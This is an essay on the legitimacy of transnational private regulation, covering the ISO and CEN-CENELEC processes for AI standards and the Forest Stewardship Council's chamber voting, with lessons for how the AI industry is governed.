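# The legitimacy of transnational private regulation and its lessons for AI industry governance

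## What private regulation is and what makes it legitimate

Transnational private regulation is rule-making by non-state bodies for firms in more than one country. The rules cover subjects such as screw threads, tropical logging, the layout of company accounts and the allocation of internet names. No statute requires firms to follow them, at least at first. Many of these bodies also check whether firms comply and penalise those that don't, for instance by withdrawing a label.

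Private regulation is an old practice. Medieval guilds did most of the regulating of trade, labour and production, as Scott points out in *Regulating Private Legislation*, and merchants had their own cross-border law. More recently, private regulation has expanded its reach. In *Transnational Private Regulation*, a survey of the research, Verbruggen and Paiement (2017) find private rules in finance, food safety, labour conditions, advertising and environmental protection. AI may be next. In September 2026, news outlets reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a standards body for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models.

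Private regulators take several forms. In a multi-stakeholder body, companies share formal power with other groups, such as unions or campaigners. A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is funded by an industry and writes and enforces rules for its own members. A supervised SRO does this under the oversight of a government agency. Some bodies, including those that set most industrial standards, fit neither description well.

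### Why private bodies write the rules

The usual explanation for transnational private regulation starts from the fact that goods and capital cross borders while most law doesn't. Fritz Scharpf's *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (1998) argues that once a firm can produce anywhere and still sell at home, a government that tightens its rules risks losing jobs, investment and tax revenue to a neighbour that doesn't. A treaty could remove that risk, but only if enough governments agree on one. At the 1992 United Nations conference in Rio, governments agreed only on vague recommendations on forests. Campaign groups and private firms then set up their own certification scheme, the Forest Stewardship Council, as Mena and Palazzo recount in *Input and Output Legitimacy of Multi-Stakeholder Initiatives* (2012).

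Expertise also matters, because the people who know how a product fails usually work for the companies that make it. A ministry that wants to write a technical rule often has to ask them anyway. Firms also sometimes write rules to keep a government from doing so. Verbruggen and Paiement cite research by Héritier and Eckert on European industry, which found that the threat of legislation makes self-regulation more likely, but that a single threat has little effect unless the government maintains it.

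Tim Bartley, whose work Verbruggen and Paiement also survey, argues that the idea of private bodies filling a gap can't explain why certification in particular became so common in forestry and labour. He sees certification as the compromise that came out of political fights over how to regulate global business. Büthe and Mattli reached a similar view by studying three standard-setters, two of them in fields that look purely technical. The interests that won had organised well at home, brought information in time and presented a single position. If that is right, private rules have winners and losers much as statutes do, and the losers may reasonably ask who made the rules.

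### How a voluntary rule becomes hard to refuse

Suppose a private committee publishes a standard for how much weight a ladder's rungs must bear and how to test them. No law requires a factory to follow it. Then a retail chain decides to stock only ladders that meet the standard, because that is easier than testing every model itself. The factory's insurer asks about the standard before quoting a price for liability cover. When a customer falls and sues, the court uses the standard to help judge what a careful manufacturer would have done. Eventually a labour ministry writes into its workplace rules that ladders meeting the standard count as safe. Nobody has ordered the factory to comply, but if it ignores the standard, it now has few shops to sell to, expensive insurance and a weak defence in court.

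The ladder example is invented, but the pressures it describes are real. Scott (2018) describes technical standards as a significant private part of the regulatory environment, even though adoption is formally voluntary. Mena and Palazzo describe how pressure spreads through supply chains. As more of a supplier's customers join a scheme, the supplier hears more often that it must comply too. Governments also apply pressure. Denmark and Sweden, for example, require state-owned companies to report according to the principles of the Global Reporting Initiative, a private body that writes guidelines for sustainability reports.

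Lenders can have the same effect. In *Constructing and contesting legitimacy and accountability in polycentric regulatory regimes* (2008), the legal scholar Julia Black cites the Equator Principles, a set of environmental and social principles that many banks impose on borrowers who want money for dams or pipelines. At the time, no single organisation issued, interpreted or revised the principles, so a borrower who disputed the meaning of one could only take it up with the bank.

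### Deserving acceptance and getting it

Voters can't remove the ladder committee as they can a parliament. Verbruggen and Paiement call this a clear legitimacy deficit because private regulators lack elected structures, usually lack powers delegated by a state, and are not readily subject to the ordinary checks on public bodies (parliamentary committees, ombudsmen, judicial review). In *The Conceptual and Constitutional Challenge of Transnational Private Regulation*, Scott, Cafaggi and Senden (2011) argue that elections are only one source of legitimacy, and that fixed procedures, courts, contract and other private law, and competition between schemes might also supply some.

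"Legitimacy" has two senses here. A body has normative legitimacy if it has a justified claim to make rules for others, and sociological legitimacy if the people and institutions concerned accept its rules. Every member of a cartel may accept its rules even though the cartel has no justified claim to make them. Conversely, some bodies have a justified claim to make rules but regulate no one because no firm follows them.

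Black is mostly interested in the sociological question, and thinks it should come first. Private regulators have no police, so they depend on acceptance to change anyone's behaviour. Black takes three grounds for acceptance from organisational sociology. People may accept a regulator because they think it serves their interests, because they think it is morally right, or because they cannot imagine an alternative. A sawmill may accept a timber label because labelled planks sell, while a shopper may accept it out of concern for forests. Acceptance out of interest is the most fragile of the three, which matters for any scheme whose members joined because it was good for business at the time.

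### Input, output and throughput

On the normative question, most of the literature borrows Scharpf's distinction between input and output legitimacy, which he bases on Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people. Input legitimacy, or government by the people, means that binding decisions should come from the real preferences of those who must live with them, so it depends on who takes part in making the rules and who represents whom. Output legitimacy, or government for the people, means that the rules should serve the common interest by solving problems that individuals, markets and voluntary cooperation can't solve.

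Input and output legitimacy can conflict. Consensus provides strong input legitimacy, since people who consented to a decision have little reason to complain about it. But where interests conflict, Scharpf notes, the search for consensus may block every effective solution. Majority voting gets more done, but the losers have to trust that the majority will take their welfare into account, and Scharpf thinks this requires some sense of belonging together. Ladder makers in Turin and house painters in Manila have little of it. Private bodies with a worldwide membership therefore have good reason to rely on consensus, but should expect to act more slowly or less ambitiously as a result.

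Scharpf later came to rank output first. His German-language essay on the euro crisis, *Die Euro-Rettung als Demokratieproblem* (2013), argues that coercive power needs a justification before anyone asks who should hold it, and that only service to the general interest can provide one. Elections are largely a safeguard, because voters can dismiss rulers who fail. Private regulators tend to have more to show in expertise than in votes, but most have no equivalent of the election that is supposed to catch failures, so ranking output first helps them less than it seems to.

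De Jongh and Theuns (2017), in *Democratic legitimacy, desirability and deficit in EU governance*, raise the more basic objection that good performance shows a body to be desirable but does not change its democratic legitimacy. They seem to be right about democratic legitimacy specifically. A private rule-setter can accept this and still offer good results as a reason to follow its rules, but a fall in ladder accidents, for example, is not evidence that the people who use ladders had a say in the rules.

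The political scientist Vivien Schmidt added a third term, throughput legitimacy, for what happens between input and output. In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2010), Schmidt complained that theorists had left the inside of the political system as a "black box", with demands going in and policies coming out. Throughput legitimacy comes from the quality of that internal procedure, which means working openly, giving reasons and handling objections fairly. For a private rule-setter, much of this takes the form of due process, the fixed steps it must follow before a rule takes effect, such as publishing a draft and leaving time for comment.

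Theorists often assume that strong output can make up for weak input, or the other way round. Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, argue that good procedure, or throughput, can't make up for weakness in either, but that bad procedure can discredit both. A committee that sets a ladder standard may publish every draft, answer every comment in writing and hear appeals. But its input is still weak if only manufacturers sit on it, and people still fall if the load limit is too low.

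The Fair Labor Association, which deals with working conditions in factories abroad, is a real example of a different mismatch. The talks that led to it in the 1990s included companies, campaign groups, unions and universities. That range of participants is hard to fault on input, but it made agreement harder. Mena and Palazzo report that the participants could not agree on living wages or on freedom of association in China, and that the unions and some of the campaign groups walked out.

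The three categories can overlap. Schmidt admits that consultation with interest groups can count as input or throughput, depending on what the groups are doing. Schmidt and Wood add that the parts of throughput can work against one another, and they warn against treating it as a checklist. In the collection they introduce, some contributors doubt that procedure alone has much normative force.

### Seven criteria

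Comparing actual regulatory bodies requires more concrete criteria. Mena and Palazzo propose seven, which they derive from theories of deliberative democracy. These theories hold that legitimate decisions come from public reasoning among those affected.

| Criterion | Side | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Input | The groups that the issue affects take part in the body's structures and processes. |
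| Procedural fairness | Input | The decision-making rules offset differences in power, so that each group has a real voice. |
| Consensual orientation | Input | Participants cooperate and keep their disagreements reasonable. |
| Transparency | Input | Outsiders can see how the body decides and how well member companies perform. |
| Coverage | Output | A large number of the firms that the rules target follow them. |
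| Efficacy | Output | The rules fit the problem. |
| Enforcement | Output | Someone verifies compliance, and breaking the rules has consequences. |

Mena and Palazzo use only Scharpf's two categories, so transparency, which Schmidt treats as throughput, lands on the input side here.

Inclusion means involving the right people, which is different from involving many. Critics of the EU Water Initiative, which aimed to bring water to sub-Saharan Africa, found that it included many Europeans but too few of the African countries that most lacked water. Procedural fairness concerns what people can do once they are included. The Fair Labor Association gives companies, campaign groups and academics equal numbers of board seats. The Kimberley Process, which deals with the diamond trade, consults companies and campaigners but leaves the decisions to governments. Consensual orientation is the vaguest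 of the seven. To measure it, Mena and Palazzo suggest reading the minutes and counting how often people changed position after hearing an argument, which is a good approach if the body publishes its minutes.

On the output side, coverage and efficacy can conflict. Firms join when they expect the benefits to exceed the costs, so a demanding rule may attract fewer of them, and a scheme can cover most of an industry by requiring little. A demanding rule may also be ineffective. Mena and Palazzo cite David Vogel's observation that many firms in developing countries try to deceive inspectors when faced with standards designed around Western brands.

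Enforcement usually relies on certification, in which an auditor finds that a firm meets a standard, and accreditation, in which someone checks the auditor. Mena and Palazzo rank monitoring by its independence. Self-monitoring ranks lowest because it makes cheating easiest, followed by monitoring by the scheme or one of its parties, and then by a commercial audit firm working for a fee. They expect most from monitoring by independent civil society or government organisations, and call only this kind "third-party". Ordinary audit language also applies that term to paid commercial certifiers, so readers can't tell from the label alone who pays the monitor.

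The list's makers concede that they can't say which criterion should outweigh another, and in 2012 they offered it as a framework for others to test. They wrote it for multi-stakeholder bodies, so it needs some adapting to fit an accounting board or an SRO, where nobody promised campaigners a seat.

### Accountability

Accountability is a relation between two parties in which one must explain its conduct and the other can judge the explanation and impose consequences. Describing the relation fully means saying who answers to whom, for what, by what standard and with what consequence. Publishing an annual report may make a body transparent, but it doesn't make the body accountable unless a specific party can judge the report and impose consequences.

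The committee that sets ladder standards has to listen to manufacturers, retailers and the ministry because each can hurt it. Manufacturers can stop paying their dues, retailers can switch to a rival standard, and the ministry can write its own rule. People who use the ladders can do none of these things. Regulators tend to be accountable to those with leverage over them, who may not be the people the rules exist to protect.

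Curtin and Senden (2011), in *Public accountability of transnational private regulation*, distinguish accountability as a virtue (a way of behaving) from accountability as a mechanism (an arrangement through which someone can hold the body to account). In Verbruggen and Paiement's summary, Curtin and Senden find that private regimes are often biased towards the interests of industrialised countries. They think elections are a poor model for correcting this, and look to checks and balances and competitive pressure instead.

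Black raises two complications. The first is the problem of many hands. If one organisation writes the rule, another audits against it and a third withdraws the certificate, each can blame the others, and it is hard to hold the rule's author responsible for enforcement it doesn't control. The second is that whoever judges the regulator depends on it for information. Organisations can describe themselves favourably without changing what they do, though Black also cites research on accounting and auditing in which the duty to give an account gradually changed how the organisation worked.

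### Several audiences at once

Black's central argument is that a private regulator faces several audiences with incompatible demands. Companies will often accept a regulator only if its main decision-makers come from the industry or have deep technical knowledge, while campaigners and governments may accept it only if a wider range of people hold those positions. With a limited number of seats, the regulator may be unable to satisfy both. Giving every objector a careful hearing also takes time, which conflicts with some audiences' demand for quick rules.

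Powerful allies can also demand concessions in return for their help. The Financial Action Taskforce, an intergovernmental body that writes standards against money laundering, wanted the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund to help enforce them. Neither would accept its blacklists of non-compliant countries, so the Taskforce dropped the blacklists.

One kind of accountability can't simply replace another. An audit may reassure people who worry about competence and honest bookkeeping, but it won't satisfy people who wanted a vote.

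A regulator in this position can try to satisfy everyone, pick the audiences it needs most, try to change what they want, or ignore some of them. Ignoring some can work for a long time, as it did for the Church of England, which in Black's example ignored demands for modern management controls. Trying to satisfy everyone can fail. Black cites Jonathan Koppell's judgment that ICANN, the body that manages internet names, kept changing its membership, structure and procedures to answer different critics and ended up with little legitimacy from anyone. But Partiti, Bijlmakers and Delimatsis (2023), in *Evolutionary dynamics of transnational private regulation*, regard the ability to change organisation, procedures and rules as a key strength of private authority. Black offers no general solution to the dilemma and says so at the outset.

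Five plain questions bring most of this down to things one can look up about a particular body:

- Who votes on the rules, and how much does each vote count?
- Who pays? Money is one route to capture, meaning control of a rule-setter by the firms it is meant to regulate.
- Who can object, and does anyone have to answer?
- Who can overrule the body? It might be a court, a government agency, an arbitrator or the members themselves.
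- What did the rules achieve? Certificates and member lists are easy to count and show coverage at best. Whether fewer people fell off ladders is harder to find out.

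## ISO: consensus among national standards bodies

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a non-governmental body in Geneva, founded in 1947. Its members are national standards bodies, one for each country. Some are private associations, such as DIN in Germany, and others are government agencies, such as China's. ISO can't make anyone follow a standard, and it doesn't certify firms. Even so, ISO and its sister organisation for electrical goods, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), accounted for 85 percent of all international standards for manufactured goods, according to *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011), a summary by the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli of their research for The Regulatory Review.

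### How a committee writes a standard

ISO divides its work among technical committees, and each national body decides how involved to be in each. P-members participate and must vote, while O-members observe but may comment and attend meetings. One national body provides the committee's secretariat, which circulates drafts, collects comments and nominates a non-voting chair. The ISO/IEC Directives (2026), the procedural rules that ISO shares with the IEC, require both the chair and the secretariat to set aside their national positions.

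Working groups of experts draft the standards. National bodies appoint most of the experts, who then act in a personal capacity rather than as representatives of their country. Most work in industry, which has the technical knowledge and can afford to send people to meetings for several years. Dues from national bodies pay for most of the Geneva offices, but employers usually cover the experts' time and travel. An engineer may therefore sit in a working group as an individual while drawing a salary from a ladder company that will have to meet the standard.

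A standard normally passes through six stages.

| Stage | What happens | What the draft needs to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | P-members vote on whether to start, usually over 12 weeks. | Two-thirds of the P-members voting, and a promise of experts from at least four or five of them |
| Preparatory | A working group writes a first draft. | Consensus in the group |
| Committee | Committee members comment for 8 to 16 weeks. | Consensus among P-members, as judged by the chair |
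| Enquiry | All national bodies, including those outside the committee, vote over 12 weeks. | Two-thirds of P-member votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Approval | All national bodies vote on the final text over six weeks. | The same two thresholds |
| Publication | ISO issues the standard. | |

A draft that passes the enquiry ballot and needs no technical changes goes straight to publication. Unlike many legislatures, committees must respond to every comment they receive at the committee and enquiry stages.

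In ISO, consensus means general agreement without sustained opposition, on substantial issues, from any important part of the interests concerned. It doesn't require unanimity. The committee's leadership decides which interests count as concerned and whether an objection counts as sustained opposition. The leadership must try in good faith to resolve sustained opposition, but may go ahead if that fails, and the objector can then appeal. These rules keep one stubborn participant from stopping the work, but they also let the people who want to finish a draft decide how serious the objections to it are.

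### A ballot that fails with a two-thirds majority

Suppose the committee on ladders has 30 P-members. In the enquiry ballot, 21 of them vote in favour, 7 vote against and 2 abstain. Abstentions don't count, so 21 of 28 votes, or 75 percent, are in favour, and the draft meets the two-thirds threshold. Another 20 national bodies from outside the committee vote, 13 in favour and 7 against. The overall count is now 34 in favour and 14 against. The draft fails because 29 percent of the votes are negative and the limit is 25 percent.

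A negative vote counts only if it comes with technical comments. If three of the seven outside bodies had voted no without comments, the tally would be 11 negative votes out of 45, or 24 percent, and the draft would pass. The rule makes it harder to block a standard for purely commercial reasons, although a country with good engineers can usually find a technical objection.

The limit on negative votes is often the harder test. When only P-members vote, a draft needs 75 percent support, because with any less, more than a quarter of the votes are against it. A draft that fails can still be approved later. ISO/IEC 29500, a document format that Microsoft had developed, failed its ballot in September 2007. After a meeting to deal with the comments, national bodies had 30 days to change their votes. Quality Digest reported that the draft then passed with 75 percent of P-member votes in favour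 and 14 percent of all votes against.

### Why governments accept the results

The World Trade Organization (WTO) Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade obliges governments to use international standards as a basis for their technical regulations. A government that bases its ladder rules on the ISO standard can expect other countries to presume that the rules are not an unnecessary obstacle to trade. If it writes its own load test instead, it may have to defend the test against a complaint from a country whose ladders fail it. The duty has exceptions, such as when the international standard would be an ineffective way to reach a legitimate goal. Wijkström and McDaniels (2013), in *International standards and the WTO TBT Agreement*, trace disputes in WTO committees, negotiations and litigation to this mix of obligation and flexibility.

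The agreement has no list of approved standard-setters, so governments needed some way to tell which standards count as international. In 2000 the committee that oversees the agreement adopted six principles, which stand among the decisions collected by the WTO (2017):

- transparency
- openness
- impartiality and consensus
- effectiveness and relevance
- coherence, which mainly means not duplicating or contradicting other international standards
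- a development dimension, which means helping developing countries to take part

Weiss (2016) reads the decision as making the process for writing a standard decisive and the name of the body that wrote it irrelevant. Weiss wrote the article for ASTM International, an American standards body that benefits from this reading because its members are companies and individuals, not national delegations. ISO has also adapted to the principles, and its Directives list all six near the beginning as principles that its procedures safeguard.

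Here public law rewards a private body for good procedure, which Schmidt calls throughput legitimacy, but sets weaker requirements for input legitimacy. Openness under the 2000 decision mainly means that standards bodies from all member countries can join, and it doesn't guarantee a place for the people who use ladders. Under the Directives, each national body must take account of all relevant interests at home, so whether a consumer group is heard depends largely on its country.

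### Who gains influence

Büthe and Mattli wanted to know who wins inside bodies like ISO. They couldn't find out from archives because private organisations have to keep very few records. Instead, they surveyed more than two thousand firms across several countries and industries and carried out over two hundred interviews, covering ISO, the IEC and the board that writes international accounting standards.

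They found frequent conflicts of interest, especially between American and European firms, with governments playing little part. Winners needed early information and a single position, and they got both largely through their domestic standards bodies. This favoured Europeans in product standards, because each European country has one main standards body, with regional organisations above it, while the United States has many competing ones. In accounting the positions were reversed, and American interests tended to prevail.

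The reversal is the best evidence for the theory, because the same side should have won in both fields if the size of a country's economy determined the outcome. ISO's rules also fit the finding. Under the Directives, national bodies should settle their position early in the work, and substantial comments that first appear at a meeting are described as "counter-productive". A group that hears about a draft late can still object, but by then the experts have made most of the choices.

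The research is limited because it relies heavily on firms' accounts of their own experience and predates much of China's growth in standard-setting. It also offers more evidence on which companies win than on how unions or consumers fare against companies.

### ISO 26000 and the stakeholder categories

ISO chose experts differently for ISO 26000, its 2010 standard on social responsibility. The standard covered labour rights, the environment and corruption, subjects on which engineers from industry had no special authority. ISO therefore asked national bodies to send experts from six categories: industry, government, labour, consumers, non-governmental organisations, and a mixed group that included researchers and consultants. The Brazilian and Swedish standards bodies led the work jointly. More than 400 experts from about 100 countries took part.

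The categories governed who drafted the text, but the national bodies still voted on it. In the enquiry ballot that closed in February 2010, 86 of the 105 bodies with a vote took part. Sixty voted in favour and 18 against, so 23.1 percent of the votes were negative. If two countries had switched from yes to no, the draft would have failed after five years of work. It passed easily in the final ballot later that year.

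ISO 26000 had a much broader range of authors than an ordinary standard, and the International Labour Organization agreed to cooperate so that the text would match existing labour conventions. On Mena and Palazzo's criteria, it does well on inclusion but badly on enforcement, because it contains only guidance and firms can't be certified for following it. ISO had decided this at the outset, which probably made it easier for industry and some governments to join. Without certificates there is no register of users, so it is hard to find out how many firms changed anything. ISO didn't make the six categories its general method, and ordinary working groups still get their members from national bodies and outside organisations with liaison status.

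### Standards that work as law

The European Union relies on private standards more openly than the WTO does. Since 1985 many of its product laws have set only "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to standards. The European Commission asks a European standards organisation to write each standard. For most products this is CEN or CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and the IEC. If the Commission finds that the resulting "harmonised standard" fits the law, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, which gives the standard legal effect. Authorities then presume that a product that follows the standard complies with the law, which is known as a presumption of conformity. A manufacturer may use another method, but must then prove that its product complies.

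Critics object that such a standard has much of the effect of a statute, yet a private committee drafts it out of public view and the standards bodies sell it. Under CEN and CENELEC's internal rules, working documents should not leave the organisations involved. DIN (2026) sells a draft of one AI standard at prices from 149.80 euros.

The EU Court of Justice has dealt with parts of this objection in two judgments. *James Elliott Construction* (2016) arose from an Irish dispute over defective stone in a building. The Court held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission publishes its reference in the Official Journal, so the Court can interpret it. It relied partly on the Commission's control over the process, including "detailed monitoring" of the drafting and a check on the final text, although the standards bodies still wrote the standards.

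In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, challenged the Commission's refusal to give them the text of several harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Court found an overriding public interest in disclosure, because the rule of law requires free access to the law.

The judgment's reach is disputed. The European Commission argued in February 2026 that a standard has no legal effect until the Official Journal refers to it, so the judgment doesn't cover drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. It added that releasing these would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, replied in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court had taken no position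 on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. The Court has therefore largely answered the complaint about paying to read the law, but has said much less about public access to the drafting process.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the European AI standards

In December 2023, ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, their main standard for organisations that develop or use AI. As a management system standard, it sets requirements for how an organisation assigns responsibilities, assesses risks, keeps records and reviews its own work, but not for how accurate or safe any particular model must be. Auditors can certify an organisation against it.

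The European Commission examined ISO/IEC 42001 and rejected it as a way to meet Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assist the police, to have a quality management system. It cited basic differences over the meaning of "risk" and over what the management system is for. ISO management standards treat risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the AI Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. A biased hiring tool that never causes its maker any trouble might therefore count as a small risk under the ISO definition but a serious one under the Act. WTO law allows regulators to reject an international standard that doesn't suit their goal.

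CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The Commission formally asked for standards in 2023, before the Act had passed, and revised the request in 2025. About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with the level of technical detail and with how the standards fitted together. In October 2025, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the two organisations told the committee to form a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They wanted the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned that the shortcuts, which included fewer stages before publication, could undermine consensus.

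The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), then postponed them to December 2027 at the earliest. The stated reasons include the late standards and delays in national enforcement. Scharpf described this drawback of consensus, but here the delay in a private committee also helped postpone statutory duties.

The first standard, EN 18286, covers the quality management system required by Article 17. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026, five years after setting up the committee, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. The Official Journal reference followed on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. EN 18286 now carries a presumption of conformity, although the Article 17 duty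 doesn't yet apply. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as one of the first in a larger set, which is to cover areas including risk management, cybersecurity and logging. Firms that already follow ISO/IEC 42001 can build on their existing system, because *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026), from the British standards body BSI, maps that system to the Act's obligations.

### Who sits on the European committee

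Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in 2025 that a few large companies dominated the AI standards work. The Commission responded by citing a JTC 21 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts.

Outsiders can't easily check either claim. The committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them, and the Commission says it holds no official statistics. The code of conduct also restricts participants from revealing one another's affiliations. The category of "independents" is a particular problem because it could include consultants with industry clients. Corporate Europe Observatory wants consultants to name those clients. Even a reliable head count wouldn't show who has the most influence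 if Büthe and Mattli are right that early information and coordination decide who gets their way.

Groups outside industry have substantive roles in JTC 21. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group for the standards on risk management and quality management. The European Trade Union Confederation chairs a task group on inclusiveness. ANEC, the European consumer organisation for standards, has experts in every working group and contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. The EU helps fund this participation. Its grants for all standards work average about 1.37 million euros a year to ANEC and 366,000 to the trade unions. These organisations still report difficulty with the length of the process and the cost of taking part, and the national bodies hold the formal vote on European standards.

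The complainant wanted JTC 21 to follow rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that this would exclude companies that provide AI systems, and with them much of the expertise. That is a fair objection to banning conflicts of interest, but a much weaker one to publishing them, since a company could still send an expert after disclosing that it employs them. About publishing conflicts, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

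The European Ombudsman, Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), Anjinho found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them. Anjinho also encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness and suggested ways to do so. The standards bodies don't have to comply, because they are private organisations outside the Ombudsman's remit.

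### Value judgements in technical form

A further criticism is that these committees answer some questions that technical expertise alone can't settle. For software that screens job applicants, a standard can specify how to measure the rates at which it wrongly rejects qualified women and qualified men, and statisticians can say which measurements are reliable. But their expertise can't determine how large a gap between the two rates is tolerable, or how many extra mistakes overall an employer should accept to shrink it. Setting a ladder's load limit also involves a trade-off, between safety and price, but people disagree less about ladder safety than about fairness in hiring.

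The Commission's answer is that the legislature decides what the law must protect, the committee works out the technical means, and the Commission checks that the two match. The Commission says that as long as they do, it has no power to interfere with technical content. This division works where the Act has already settled the value question, but often it hasn't. For example, the Act says that the risk remaining after a provider has taken precautions must be acceptable, but gives no figure. A committee made up partly of industry experts can either set the figure, which is a political decision, or tell each company to set and document its own limit, which leaves that decision to the regulated company.

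Public authorities can overrule the committee. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard in the Official Journal, and the AI Act lets it write "common specifications" instead, though in February 2026 it had no plans to. The European Parliament and the member states can formally object to a standard after it has been cited. But these authorities can use their powers against a value judgement only if someone spots it in a long technical document, and the minutes that would show who argued for it and why are closed to the public.

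## The Forest Stewardship Council: equal votes for industry, environmental and social groups

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) writes standards for responsible forestry and licenses a label for wood and paper from forests that meet them. Environmental groups, social groups and parts of the timber industry founded it in 1993, the year after governments failed to agree on a forest convention at Rio. Unlike ISO, FSC gives equal shares of the vote directly to companies, environmental groups and social groups.

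Campaigners wanted a label because they had few other ways to influence logging abroad. A boycott of tropical timber hurt careful loggers as much as reckless ones, and it could make a standing forest worth less than farmland. With a label, campaigners could ask shoppers to buy from the careful loggers. Retailers wanted one because customers had started asking where their wood came from. An early edition of FSC's principles describes a growing number of certification schemes, including some in which companies certified themselves. A furniture chain had no easy way to check such claims, and protesters were unlikely to trust a label that the chain had designed, but more likely to trust one that environmental groups had helped to write. IKEA and the home-improvement chain B&Q became donors to FSC.

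### How the votes work

FSC's *Statuts* (2026), the organisation's constitution, give the highest authority to a General Assembly of all members, which meets at least every three years. Each member joins one of three chambers. The economic chamber includes forestry companies, manufacturers, retailers and consultants. The social chamber includes unions, development charities and community groups, and the environmental chamber includes conservation groups. Indigenous organisations join whichever chamber fits their main purpose.

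Each chamber has a third of the votes, however many members it has. Within each chamber, the votes are split equally between members from the global North and members from the global South, so there are six sub-chambers with a sixth of the total each. FSC explains to applicants that organisations share 90 percent of the votes in a sub-chamber and individuals share 10 percent.

Industry can't outvote the other groups by recruiting more members, because the organisations in each sub-chamber share a fixed 15 percent of all votes (90 percent of a sixth). Suppose the northern economic sub-chamber has 200 member companies and the southern social one has 50 member organisations. Each company then has 0.075 percent of all votes and each social organisation has 0.3 percent. If another 100 companies joined, each company's share would fall to 0.05 percent.

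The rules that FSC (2025) used at its latest assembly set three tests for a motion:

- Members with more than half of the voting power in each chamber must take part.
- More than half of the votes in every chamber must be in favour.
- Two-thirds of all votes must be in favour.

Abstentions count towards the first test but not the other two. A chamber can't block a motion indefinitely by staying away, because the statutes allow a second ballot by post or email without the participation test. If a motion passes the vote, FSC treats it as having met no sustained opposition, whereas ISO leaves that judgement to a committee's leadership.

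The second test gives each chamber a veto. If every environmental and social member supports a motion but only 49 percent of the economic chamber does, the motion fails despite 83 percent support overall. Half of one chamber, or a sixth of all votes, is enough to block a motion, so a single sub-chamber can do it by voting as a bloc. The third test can block a motion even when a majority of every chamber supports it, for example when support is 60 percent in all three.

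In its analysis *Key changes blocked by industry at “make or break” FSC meeting*, the British group Earthsight, which investigates illegal logging, gives figures for three motions that failed at the 2022 assembly in Bali.

| Motion | Votes in favour, overall | Votes in favour, economic chamber |
|---|---|---|
| 5: change the culture at FSC's head office | 52% | 29% |
| 30: make it mandatory to trace wood through the supply chain | 74% | 46% |
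| 54: require firms that advertise a supply-chain certificate to handle some certified wood | 69% | 26% |

Motion 30 would have passed if about one in twenty of the economic chamber's votes had switched. Earthsight describes all three motions as vetoed by industry, which is right for Motions 30 and 54. But Motion 5 also fell well short of two-thirds overall, so under the current rules it would have failed even with a narrow majority in the economic chamber.

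The other chambers use the veto too. At the same assembly, 73 percent of the economic chamber supported Motion 34, which would have let FSC expel members for denigrating it, and the social and environmental chambers voted it down. But a motion to strengthen the code of conduct passed in 2025, and the statutes now allow FSC to expel a member that doesn't sincerely support the organization and its activities. A member that contests the decision can take it to the General Assembly.

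The system does very well on Mena and Palazzo's criteria of inclusion and procedural fairness, but it makes rules hard to change in either direction. A change needs support in all three chambers, so half of one chamber can block it.

A board of twelve runs FSC between assemblies, with two northern and two southern members from each chamber. Certifiers, trade associations and government-controlled bodies can't sit on the board, but they can join the economic chamber and vote there on motions, including those about how FSC supervises certifiers. The statutes require members to abstain when their interests conflict with FSC's, but a certifier may sincerely believe that a lighter rule is good for everyone and so see no reason to abstain.

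### From the forest to the label

FSC's members approve principles and criteria on subjects such as workers' rights, Indigenous land and the protection of valuable habitats. FSC doesn't inspect forests itself, so a forestry company that wants a certificate hires a certifier to audit the forest. The certificate lasts five years, with an audit every year.

For a wooden ladder to carry the label, the companies that handle the wood on its way from the forest also need certificates. These "chain of custody" certificates show that a sawmill or factory has a system for tracking certified wood. They don't show that all or even any of its wood is certified, and Motion 54 was meant to reduce confusion about this.

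ASI, a separate company that FSC set up in 2006, accredits the certifiers. FSC's *Governance* cites this check as one reason for the label's credibility. The check was limited in the early years. ASI had three managers for the FSC programme in both 2008 and 2011, while the number of certificates grew from about 8,000 to more than 22,000.

FSC handles complaints about a company's wider conduct under its Policy for Association. The policy lets FSC cut ties with a company involved in illegal logging, forest destruction or human rights violations, even if the damage happened outside the company's certified forests. A panel with one member from each chamber used to examine the complaint before the board decided. In Eco-Business' 2020 report *Pressure on FSC to address transparency and conflict of interest concerns*, Kim Carstensen, then FSC's director general, described the panel as a weakness.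 Carstensen said that with a very large company, almost everyone who knew the country had already had some involvement with the company. Board members also had to withdraw from discussions because of conflicts of interest, and if too many withdrew, the board couldn't decide.

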